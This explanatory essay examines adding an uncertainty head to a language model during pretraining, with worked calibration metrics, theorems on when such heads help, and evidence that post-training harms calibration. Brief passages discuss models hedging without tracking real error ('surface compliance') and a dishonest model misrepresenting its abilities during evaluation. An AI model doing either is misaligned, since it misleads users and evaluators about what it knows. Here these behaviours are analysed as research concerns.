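# Training a language model to predict its own uncertainty during pretraining

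## What an uncertainty head is and what it is meant to achieve

An uncertainty head is a small module added to a language model that estimates how likely the model is to be wrong. It outputs a number alongside the model's text, for instance a 30% chance that the answer just given contains an error. Several groups have added such heads to finished models. A more ambitious proposal is to train the head during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of text. A model that has tracked its own errors from the start might keep doing so through post-training, the later stage that turns it into an assistant and teaches it how answers should sound. There is little direct evidence for this, and most of the relevant evidence comes from heads trained later or from other kinds of extra output.

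### Next-token prediction, hidden states and heads

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, it takes in a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes a penalty called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50%, 1.39 if it was 25%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it. The program repeats these steps throughout pretraining.

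*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (2026) describes the standard arrangement, in which a large shared network, the backbone, turns the text so far into a hidden state, a vector of numbers at each token position. An output head then multiplies that vector by a matrix to get one score per vocabulary token, and the scores are converted to probabilities. The output head is thin, and nearly all the computation happens in the backbone. A second head can take the same vector as its input. In its simplest form, an uncertainty head is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, mapped to a value between 0 and 1.

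Heads of this kind already existed in 2022, when *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* used one, called a value head, to estimate whether a model knew the answer to a question. More recently, *Gaokerena* (2026), which describes a family of small Persian medical models, built on a head designed by Shelmanov and colleagues. That head takes in the backbone's attention maps and token probabilities and estimates whether each factual claim in an answer is supported or made up. Its designers froze the backbone and trained only the head. Freezing protects the model's language ability, but it also limits the head to information the backbone already happened to compute.

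### The combined objective

Joint training removes the freeze. The model learns from one loss with two parts:

L = L_language + λ·L_uncertainty

L_language is the next-token loss described above, and L_uncertainty is a penalty for bad estimates of error. With a common choice of penalty, if the head estimates a 0.3 chance of error, the penalty is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 when the model is wrong and 0.3² = 0.09 when it is right. The weight λ sets how much this penalty counts relative to the next-token loss. At λ = 0, this is ordinary pretraining. As λ grows, training can sacrifice more accuracy in predicting text to better estimate where the predictions fail.

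Training updates each backbone parameter using the gradient of L_language plus λ times the gradient of L_uncertainty. This combined update distinguishes the proposal from fitting a head afterwards. An engineer can also use stop-gradient to block the second term before it reaches the backbone, so that the head learns from the backbone without changing it.

The language term keeps the model fluent and also stops it from making its errors predictable by always being wrong. That would minimize L_uncertainty on its own, but it would raise the language loss far too much to minimize the two terms together. Milder versions are at least conceivable, such as a model that fails more consistently, and so more predictably, on some class of question. λ governs how strongly training favors them.

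Summing losses is normal practice in pretraining. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) adds to the next-token loss a second loss for ranking upcoming tokens by how soon they appear. Multi-token prediction, an older technique, trains several heads on one shared trunk to try to improve the trunk's internal representations. These precedents make the combined objective look feasible, but they provide little evidence about whether it would help. Their extra targets are text from the corpus and never change, whereas an uncertainty head must predict whether the model is wrong, which depends on the model and changes as it learns.

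People often say informally that this objective gives the model a "reward" for knowing when it is wrong, by which they can only mean a lower loss. Reinforcement learning is a different procedure, in which the model writes a whole answer, a scoring rule grades it, and training makes highly graded answers more likely. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* describes an example called RLCR, in which researchers added a term to the reward that penalises the gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual accuracy. RLCR trains what the model writes, whereas the pretraining objective trains a number computed alongside the text.

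### Four claims in a chain

For the proposal to deliver an assistant that is honest about its doubts, four things have to be true:

1. The signals that reach the head contain information about likely error.
2. The gradient of the head's loss makes the backbone represent that information, and represent it better than next-token training alone would.
3. The representation survives post-training.
4. The assistant's words come to draw on it.

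Each can fail separately. For some errors, the information is missing. If ten thousand web pages repeat the same false date, a model trained on them may well process that date exactly as it processes true ones. Other uncertainty is easy to detect but has nothing to do with ignorance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) makes the usual distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it would not help anyone predict a fair coin correctly more than half the time. Next-token probabilities mix the two. An even split between heads and tails after "the coin came up" is correct, but an even split between two cities after "the capital of Burkina Faso is" means the model has not learned the capital. A head that only copied the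 spread of the probabilities would treat these cases alike.

The division is contested. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) argues that sorting all uncertainty into two categories creates conflicts, particularly for systems that interact with users, and says researchers should study underspecification in its own right. For example, a user may ask when the king died without saying which king. The uncertainty comes from the missing detail rather than from chance or ignorance of history, and a clarifying question removes it.

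Even if the information exists, the extra gradient may do nothing useful, because the backbone may already carry it. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, a series of forum notes, Hua regards overconfidence in AI systems as a neglected problem but expects pretraining to make a model well calibrated token by token, leaving only the task of eliciting that calibration more generally. If Hua is right, a second loss in pretraining mostly duplicates the first. The gradient may also teach the wrong thing. Most models fail questions about obscure chemistry, so a head can score decently by learning which topics are hard, without learning anything about the state of its own model. Self-monitoring requires more than that. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), a study of models trained to predict their own accuracy, defines metacognitive monitoring as the ability to assess one's own knowledge states.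 In the study, the model gives its estimate before it answers, so that the estimate reflects what it knows and not how well it can check a finished answer.

Post-training optimises for other objectives and can disturb the calibration learned during pretraining. Unless the developers keep L_uncertainty in the post-training loss, none of the later losses preserves that calibration.

The uncertainty head's estimate and the model's text are separate outputs, and training does not necessarily connect them. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that even when a model contains information that predicts its own success, that information often doesn't change what the model does.

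A chain of claims like this is less likely to hold than it feels. For example, if each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold about 41% of the time. But the proposal could still be useful if it succeeded only in part. If only the claim about information holds, an operator still gets an error detector and can send doubtful answers to a human reviewer, but does not get a model that expresses its uncertainty to the user.

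### Honest expression and surface compliance

Suppose two assistants each answer 100 geography questions, get 20 wrong, and open 20 of their answers with "I'm not certain, but". The first assistant hedges on the 20 answers it gets wrong. The second hedges on 20 questions about places with unfamiliar names, and 16 of those answers are right, the same rate as for its unhedged answers. Someone who counted hedges would rate the assistants equally modest, but a user who double-checked every hedged answer would catch all of the first assistant's mistakes and only four of the second's.

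The other assistant shows surface compliance, meaning that it produces the hedges that training rewards, but these don't track any internal estimate of error. Post-training could cause this because it commonly relies on a preference model, a network trained on human choices to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Rozhkov, in an undated proposal on hallucination, argues that such a model probably contains no more factual knowledge than the model it grades and may respond to tone instead, so that training optimises convincingness over truth. The assistant would then learn to hedge wherever modesty looks good to raters, or to stop hedging if they prefer confident prose. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* similarly notes that some training signals reward a confident guess over an honest admission of uncertainty.

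"Honest" here means that the model's words match its internal estimate, and implies nothing about intention. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes factual calibration, in which stated confidence agrees with accuracy, from faithful calibration, in which stated confidence agrees with what the model internally computes. A model can look factually calibrated while misreporting its internal state, or faithfully report an internal estimate that is badly off. An uncertainty head aims to improve the estimate. The last claim in the chain is that the model will report that estimate faithfully, which is harder to train for because nobody observes the estimate directly.

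### Measuring confidence on ten answers

Three measures recur in this literature, and a small example can define them. A model answers ten questions and gets six right. It gives 80% confidence to five answers, four of which are right, and 40% confidence to the other five, two of which are right.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. This model is perfectly calibrated, since four in five of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct, as are two in five of those it gives with 40% confidence. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, which *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) uses. It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, which gives 0 for this model.

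Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. If the right answer has higher confidence in 12 pairs and the two tie in 10, the AUROC is (12 + 5)/24 = 0.71.

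The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. The four right answers at 80% contribute 0.04 each, the wrong one at 80% contributes 0.64, the two right ones at 40% contribute 0.36 each and the three wrong ones at 40% contribute 0.16 each. Dividing the total of 2.0 by the ten answers gives a score of 0.20. The Brier score is suitable as a training loss because it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster who believes the chance is 80% gets the best expected score by saying 80%.

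The table gives the same three numbers for other ways a model with six right answers out of ten could have stated its confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 60% on all ten | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on five (four right), 80% on five (two right) | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.285 |
| 80% on five (three right), 40% on five (three right) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.28 |

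A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time.

The last two rows have nearly identical Brier scores but opposite defects, a difference that is hidden when only the Brier score is reported. The model that assigns 90% and 80% is overconfident, but its ordering is informative, and reading 90% as 80% and 80% as 40% lowers its score to 0.20. The other model scatters its 40% labels evenly over right and wrong answers, so its ordering is uninformative, and the best relabelling is 60% everywhere, which scores 0.24. This second model is a numerical example of surface compliance. The Brier score equals a calibration penalty, minus a credit for sorting answers into better and worse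 groups, plus a constant for how mixed the outcomes are. That is 0.085 − 0.04 + 0.24 for the overconfident model and 0.04 − 0 + 0.24 for the scattered one.

Discrimination can also mislead. It partly reflects how good the model is at the task, so *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns that a difference in AUROC between two models may reflect skill at answering rather than self-monitoring. Discrimination can vary by subject too. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of stated confidence from 33 models, includes one with a respectable overall AUROC of 0.712 that scores 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485, no better than chance, on natural science.

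### The case for acting early, and the reply

Testing an idea in pretraining is expensive, so the proposal needs a reason to train the uncertainty head then rather than later. Arguments for doing so come mainly from forum posts, and none of those considered here is based on an experiment with a head trained during pretraining.

Some of the posts start from the idea that assistant training suppresses uncertainty and that it would be better to record it. One would have a system log each spike in its uncertainty, have a human reviewer respond to the question behind it, and use the responses in a later round of fine-tuning. *Proposal: Tune LLMs to Use Calibrated Language* suggests having a second model break an assistant's answer into factual statements. The version of the assistant from before post-training supplies a confidence for each statement, the second model rewords the answer to match,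 and the assistant trains on the result. Both schemes would work on a model that has already been pretrained, so they support preserving the uncertainty signal but give no particular reason to add a loss that strengthens it.

*Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* makes the argument more fully. It claims that language models lack many of the habits people use to catch their own mistakes, and that this could matter a great deal for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. Researchers plan to rely on such models for alignment work, and a model that flatters them and produces plausible errors could mislead them without any ill intent. The essay calls this route to disaster "slop, not scheming". Better self-checking might also make a model's behavior more consistent, by catching an action that conflicts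 with most of its training before the model carries it out.

The essay's argument about what models learn from text bears on when to train an uncertainty head, though the essay does not propose one. Models learn grammar and meaning very directly from text. They learn reasoning less directly, and they learn hardly anything about managing their own reasoning, since few writers describe how they do this. Reinforcement learning may mostly select among skills that pretraining has already produced. If both claims are right, a skill that is missing at the end of pretraining will be hard to add, and a loss computed from the model's own errors would teach something that the text leaves out. However, the essay also cites evidence that reinforcement learning puts existing representations to new uses, which might be enough to add the skill after pretraining.

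Even if all of this is right, the essay's argument applies only partly to an uncertainty head. The essay includes planning, choosing a strategy and deciding when to double-check in metacognition. Liu and colleagues divide the field into monitoring, which forms judgments of uncertainty and progress, and control, which acts on them. An uncertainty head provides only monitoring, as a single number.

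The main objection to acting early, which the essay's author concedes, is that a system that catches its own errors is more capable in general. The same work therefore speeds up the development of powerful AI, and it makes a system with bad aims more competent at pursuing them. The author leans towards thinking the trade is worthwhile but admits to not knowing. Liu and colleagues also worry that a dishonest model could use its self-knowledge to misrepresent its abilities during evaluation. The way the head is trained matters here because a head fitted to a frozen backbone gives its estimate to the operator and leaves the model unchanged, while joint training aims to put the same information inside the backbone, where the model can use it.

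## What a pretrained model already knows about its own errors

The next-token loss already teaches a model a good deal about its own errors, so an uncertainty head is worth adding only if ordinary pretraining leaves something out. Suppose a model gives its most likely token a probability of 80% at many places in the corpus, but that token comes next at only 70% of them. The model's average loss on whether that token comes next is 0.64. Lowering the probability to 70% would cut that loss to 0.61, so training moves the parameters in that direction, and this simple kind of overconfidence tends to disappear.

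In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general version. They multiply all of a model's probabilities above a certain threshold by a common factor and show that the rate at which the loss changes equals the model's calibration gap at that threshold. If the network is flexible enough to make this adjustment, both the rate and the gap are zero at a minimum of the loss. This is a weak guarantee because it covers only one threshold, and a model that gave every possible text the same probability would also have no gap, despite having learned nothing about language.

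Still, real pretrained models appear well calibrated when measured. OpenAI's histograms for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the pretrained model was close to perfectly calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five open base models, which have had no post-training, on 22,267 trivia questions and found expected calibration errors between 0.017 and 0.097.

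### Uncertainty directions in the hidden states

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, looked for the same knowledge inside the network. They tested six base models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on 16 datasets of trivia, science, common sense, arithmetic and code, and recorded whether each answer was right. Then, without changing the model's weights, they fitted a logistic regression at each layer to predict from the hidden state whether the answer was right. The regression's coefficients define a direction in hidden-state space along which the chance of error rises.

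The table gives the share of test questions on which the best layer's classifier correctly predicted whether the model would answer correctly. TriviaQA and PopQA contain factual questions, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems. The last column is the average of the published figures over all 16 datasets.

| Base model | TriviaQA | PopQA | GSM8K | Average of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.716 | 0.857 | 0.444 | 0.67 |
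| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.742 | 0.793 | 0.688 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.577 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.550 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.717 | 0.817 | 0.682 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.782 | 0.833 | 0.878 | 0.72 |

Model size makes little difference, at least within the Llama family. The accuracies are modest and probably slightly inflated, since they come from the best layer for each dataset. Cohen and colleagues compare them with a chance level of 0.5, which is the right comparison only where a model gets half the questions right. If a model failed 80% of the questions in a dataset, a classifier that always predicted failure would score 0.80. Cohen and colleagues also don't compare the classifiers with the model's output probabilities. The hidden states clearly contain some information about errors, but the next-token distribution could provide the same information.

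The directions also differ from one dataset to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B most of them are nearly perpendicular, and a classifier fitted to one dataset often falls to near chance on another. There are exceptions, such as three sets of arithmetic problems whose directions carry over to one another in Qwen2.5-7B. A pretrained model therefore seems to have many local signals of uncertainty but no general one. An uncertainty head trained on all kinds of text might usefully combine these signals. It might also work better attached to a middle layer than at the end, beside the output head, where the simplest design puts it, because the classifiers worked best between half and three-quarters of the way through the layers.

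### Why a correct distribution leaves a head nothing to add

In a given context, let p(i) be the model's probability that token i comes next, and let q(i) be the true probability. The model's top token is right with probability q(top), and the expected loss is −Σ q(i) log p(i). If the model's next-token distribution is correct in every context, then p = q, and these become p(top) and the entropy of the model's distribution, −Σ p(i) log p(i). Both can then be computed from the output probabilities alone.

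For example, suppose that after "The treaty was signed in" the model gives Paris 0.6, Vienna 0.2 and Geneva 0.2, treating each city as one token. The chance that its top token is wrong is 0.4. The expected loss is 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.95. An uncertainty head that predicted errors as well as possible would output 0.4, and one that predicted the loss as well as possible would output 0.95. A line of code can compute either number from the model's existing output.

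The premise requires much more than calibration, though. In *Predict the Next Word*, Ilia and Aziz (2024) used 2,687 text openings, for each of which about 40 people had supplied the next word. GPT-2, an early, small language model, had a calibration error of only 0.02 when they scored it against the words that actually came next. But on average, 64% of its probability would have to move to other words to match the human distribution. Two halves of the human group differed from each other by 42%, so some of that distance is sampling noise. Ilia and Aziz had to replace about 60% of GPT-2's distributions with human ones before the distances looked like those between people. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, did hardly better than GPT-2. These models are old, and current ones may come closer to the human distribution, but a low calibration error wouldn't show that they do.

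### When a head can beat the model's own estimate

A head trained to predict a model's errors can improve on the model's own probabilities even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the model gives Paris a probability of 0.6 and the other two cities 0.2 each for every treaty, and half the treaties are famous and half obscure. Paris is right for 80% of the famous treaties and 40% of the obscure ones, and the other two cities split the rest equally in each group. Overall, Paris is right 60% of the time and each other city 20%, so the model is calibrated. A head that can tell famous treaties from obscure ones will predict a 20% chance of error for the famous ones and 60% for the obscure ones. Its average squared error is 0.20, compared with 0.24 for the model's constant 40%.

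But distinguishing famous treaties from obscure ones, which helps the head, would also help the model predict text. If the model gave Paris a probability of 0.8 for famous treaties and 0.4 for obscure ones, its next-token loss would fall from 0.95 to 0.86. Its probabilities would then match the head's predictions, so the head would no longer have an advantage.

Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) prove in *When does a predictor know its own loss?* that this exchange is general. Their theorem concerns a model that assigns a probability p to a yes-or-no label y, with yes counting as 1 and no as 0, and incurs a bounded proper loss such as (y − p)². The model's own estimate of its loss is the expected loss if p is right, which depends only on p and equals p(1 − p) for the squared loss. A head's advantage is the mean squared error of the model's estimate minus that of the head's prediction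 of the loss.

The other quantity in the theorem is the multicalibration error, which measures miscalibration within groups of inputs. Take a set of weighting functions, for instance one that equals 1 on obscure treaties and 0 elsewhere. For each function, average (y − p) times the weight over all inputs and ignore the sign. The multicalibration error is the largest result. For any class of heads,

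½ × (best advantage) ≤ multicalibration error ≤ √(best advantage)

Each weighting function here is the gap between a head's estimate and the model's own estimate, multiplied by a factor that depends on p. The right-hand side also counts blends of a head with the model's estimate. A head with an advantage of 0.02 therefore implies a miscalibration of at least 0.01, and a miscalibration of 0.1 implies that some head or blend has an advantage of at least 0.01.

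Because of the factor that depends on p, no head that predicts the squared loss can gain anything at p = 0.5, however wrong that probability is. The loss there is 0.25 whichever way the label turns out. Predicting whether the answer is wrong avoids this problem because that outcome always depends on the label. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) restates the theorem for that case.

An uncertainty head that receives only the output probability can correct plain miscalibration, which simple rescaling would also fix. If it reads hidden states, it can correct the probabilities for any group of inputs that those states distinguish and on which the model is miscalibrated. The backbone computes these states from the text, so they contain no information beyond it, and the uncertainty head helps only where the output head has failed to use what the backbone computed. Outside information can help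 predict errors however well trained the model is. For example, a hospital can use a patient's history to predict the errors of a model that received only the X-ray.

Gollakota and colleagues apply the result to networks that train a prediction head and a loss-prediction head side by side, which is close to the proposal for pretraining. At the end of training, either the loss-prediction head is hardly better than the model's own estimate, or the prediction head is not optimal. They consider the first outcome ideal, but suggest that the extra head could still help during training by exposing regions where calibration fails, so that the network can correct them. A successful uncertainty head might therefore make itself redundant. They didn't test this. Their experiments used small classifiers on two tables of bank customers, and the loss predictors gained most where the classifiers were worst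 calibrated and almost nothing where calibration was good.

A language model doesn't fit the theorem's assumptions exactly, but none of the differences seems to rule out applying it. The theorem assumes two labels, while a language model's vocabulary has many thousands of tokens. The next-token loss also has no upper bound, so it needs extra constraints. A more important limitation is that the theorem only covers a head that predicts the loss on the model's own task. Good next-token predictions don't by themselves make a head redundant if it predicts something else, such as whether a whole answer is true.

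*Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest parallel in language models. They fitted a probe to eleven measures of how the internal state changes from layer to layer, in nine post-trained models on five multiple-choice datasets. To score it, they ranked answers by confidence and averaged the error rate over every cut-off, from keeping only the most confident answers to keeping them all. The probe beat the model's top output probability in 41 of 45 combinations of model and dataset. In the five combinations where the output probability did worst, the probe lowered the average error rate by 11 to 22 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU, a broad exam where the output probability already did well, the reduction was 0.2 points. This pattern fits the theorem, though loosely, because the score also depends on how accurate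 the model is. The probe had to be fitted to each model and task. In preliminary tests on datasets left out of the fitting, it beat the output probability only some of the time.

### From tokens to whole answers

The redundancy argument applies to single tokens, but people want to know whether a whole answer is right. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of one exact wording. Ten tokens at 95% each multiply to 60%, and a model that is certain about Paris still splits its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris". Averaging over tokens removes the effect of length but can hide the model's doubt about a key word, such as a name. Once the model has written the wrong name, the rest of the sentence may be easy to predict, which raises the average. Even a model that predicted text perfectly would be predicting what people write, including their mistakes.

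A model's uncertainty can also be lost when it picks a token. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model that assigned equal probability to every date would be perfectly calibrated about an unknown birthday, but it would still output a single date, worded just like one it had learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that calibration makes such errors unavoidable for facts that follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved an earlier version of this result for text generated without a prompt.

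The problem is smaller for very short answers. Huang and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities as the confidence in their trivia test, and the base models were nearly calibrated. A pretrained model's probabilities can therefore work as a measure of confidence in the whole answer when the answer is little more than a name.

### What post-training does to expressed confidence

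Huang and colleagues asked the post-trained version of each base model the same questions. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%.

| Model | Accuracy, base → post-trained | Calibration error | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 97 → 1,366 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 50 → 1,768 |
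| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 38 → 596 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 56 → 560 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 104 → 2,061 |

The damage to calibration is large in every pair, though somewhat smaller than the table suggests. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points, which alone accounts for up to about 0.1 of each rise in calibration error. Answering in a longer sentence can also raise a chat model's average token probability without raising the probability it assigns to the fact.

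Huang and colleagues then gave three of the post-trained models the same bare prompts as the base models, without the chat format. Confident errors fell but remained 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase to changed weights, but I think their counts support this only weakly. For Mistral-7B, confident errors rose from 63 in the base model to 864 with bare prompts and 1,630 in the chat format, so about half the increase remained with bare prompts. For LLaMA-3-8B, the counts were 18, 108 and 637, so about 85% of the increase disappeared without the chat format.

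It's also unclear which part of post-training makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites a 2023 analysis that attributes the problem to synthetic data and to instruction tuning, which trains a model on example answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points to reinforcement learning. Its experiments started from Qwen3-4B, which had already gone through reinforcement learning, and trained it further on the same data with different methods. Training on example answers gave a calibration error of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while more reinforcement learning gave 0.135 and 0.809. But the data included tasks in which the model judged its own answers, so this result mainly shows that further training can repair the damage, not that ordinary instruction tuning is harmless.

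### Tests that reward guessing

Reinforcement learning can distort a model's probabilities by rewarding it for always choosing the most likely answer. In the treaty example, suppose the probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 are all correct, and a grader gives one point for the right city and nothing otherwise. A model that samples from this distribution earns 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.44 points on average, while a model that always answers Paris earns 0.6. Training on this reward pushes the probability of Paris towards 100%, which reflects the best strategy for earning points and no longer the chance that Paris is correct.

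When a benchmark grades answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" earns no points. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade this way, and the tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model that it loses t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, so that guessing raises its expected score only when its confidence exceeds t. If t is 90%, it loses nine points for a mistake.

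This argument is about incentives and doesn't measure how much benchmark scores shape any developer's training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that developers optimize what they measure and mostly don't measure calibration. Under both arguments, the model could keep all its knowledge of its errors but no longer be rewarded for using it.

### A fault in expression or in knowledge

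If post-training mostly changes how the model acts on its uncertainty, the information should still be in the hidden states, and several findings suggest it is. *BaseCal* (2026) reports recovering calibrated confidence from the hidden states of post-trained models using signals from the base model. Cohen and colleagues found that their classifiers worked better after instruction tuning. The average of their published figures over the 16 datasets rises from 0.69 to 0.73 for Llama-3.1-8B but stays at 0.72 for Qwen3-14B, so neither shows a sign of lost information.

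Huang and colleagues have the best evidence on the other side. They tested semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how much the groups vary. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51, about chance, in post-trained models. When they resampled each confident error ten times, the same false name kept coming up in 68% of cases. They also used the Logit Lens, which applies the model's output head to earlier layers to see which token each layer would predict. In Mistral-7B, confident errors and confident correct answers followed almost the same path until late in the network.

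I don't think this shows that the knowledge is gone. Semantic entropy is computed only from a model's answers, so it fails when training has made those answers uniform, whatever the hidden states contain. The Logit Lens can detect doubt only if it appears as competing tokens. A probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers can detect other forms. Eusebi and colleagues' probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than output probability did within nearly every band of similar probabilities. However, their questions were multiple choice and Huang and colleagues' were open-ended, so a probe might still fail on the persistent false names.

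If the problem is mostly in how the model expresses uncertainty, then it already has an uncertainty signal that its answers don't reflect. Connecting that signal to what the model says would be more urgent than strengthening it during pretraining. Either way, a head trained during pretraining has to outperform a probe on an ordinary base model, which takes little compute to train.

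## Choosing what the head predicts and how it is scored

An uncertainty head learns to predict whatever its labels measure, and "the model is wrong" can mean several different things. In the earlier coin example, an even split between heads and tails is correct, while in the example about the capital of Burkina Faso, an even split between Ouagadougou (the capital) and Bobo-Dioulasso (the second-largest city) reflects ignorance. Only some labels let a head distinguish these two cases.

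### Next-token error

The easiest labels to get come from pretraining itself. At every position, the training program already compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, so it can also give the head a yes-or-no label (whether the model's top token was wrong) or a number to predict (the loss). A trillion tokens of text give a label for each token, and each label reflects the model at that training step.

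However, these labels don't separate the two contexts. The model's top token is wrong half the time both after "the coin came up" and across many facts on which the model is evenly split. A perfect head would output 50% in both cases, which is already the probability a well-trained model gives its top token.

Predicting the loss has the same problem. The expected loss is 0.69 in both contexts. All of the coin's loss is noise that even a perfect model would incur, but a well-informed model's loss on the capital would be close to zero, so nearly all of it is due to ignorance. Subtracting the noise from the predicted loss would separate the two cases, leaving 0 for the coin and about 0.69 for the capital. But a corpus usually contains only one continuation of each context, which isn't enough to measure how much continuations vary.

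### Whether a whole answer is right

The noise matters less if the head only has to judge questions with definite answers. The value head in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* predicts P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before the model has written one. To get the labels, researchers at Anthropic sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from a model's own probabilities, and a program compared each one with the reference answer. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the training set included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". Training then pushes the head's estimate towards two-thirds.

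The head can produce an estimate at any token, but the researchers trained it only at the last token of the question. They trained the whole model along with the head, rather than training a probe on frozen hidden states. They used very large batches of 7,680 examples because individual labels are noisy. Even with 30 answers to a question, the measured success rate has a standard error of 9 percentage points if the model's true rate is 50%.

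For a model with 52 billion parameters, the table compares a head trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks. The LAMBADA task is to predict the missing last word of a passage. Neither head trained on GSM8K.

| Test questions | AUROC: trivia only | AUROC: four tasks | Brier: trivia only | Brier: four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
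| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia head works well on trivia but transfers poorly. Its Brier score on LAMBADA is worse than the 0.25 that a constant estimate of 50% would get, because the head gave nearly every passage a low chance of success. It ranked arithmetic questions well but gave badly calibrated probabilities for them. Training on four tasks helped everywhere, including on GSM8K, though the head went from mostly underconfident to overconfident there. A head that must work on all kinds of text therefore seems to need labels from many kinds of question.

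Other results suggest the head learned more than which topics are hard. When the researchers asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, although the head had never trained on questions with source material. They also compared two 12-billion-parameter models with different pretraining data. Each model's head gave an average P(IK) about 6 points higher to questions that only its own model could answer than to questions that only the other could. A head that measured only general difficulty would not show this pattern, but the effect is small.

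The label can also be misleading when random guesses are often right. A model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random. Its label will then indicate fairly good knowledge even if the model hasn't learned what "composite" means.

The main obstacle to using this target in pretraining is the compute needed to produce labels. If an answer takes ten tokens, labelling one question requires generating 300 tokens. Each label also needs a question with a reference answer, which most text doesn't provide. Labels go out of date too, because a model may fail a question early in pretraining and answer it easily later, so a developer would have to keep sampling new answers.

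### Labels from other models

A larger model can supply labels for ordinary text without questions or grading. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin et al., 2024) took tokens where a small model was uncertain and checked whether a much larger one was too. The small model's uncertainty counts as epistemic if the larger model is confident, and as roughly aleatoric if both are uncertain. For example, "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, so a larger model will probably be confident where a small one is not. "Vänern is" has many natural continuations, so both models should be uncertain.

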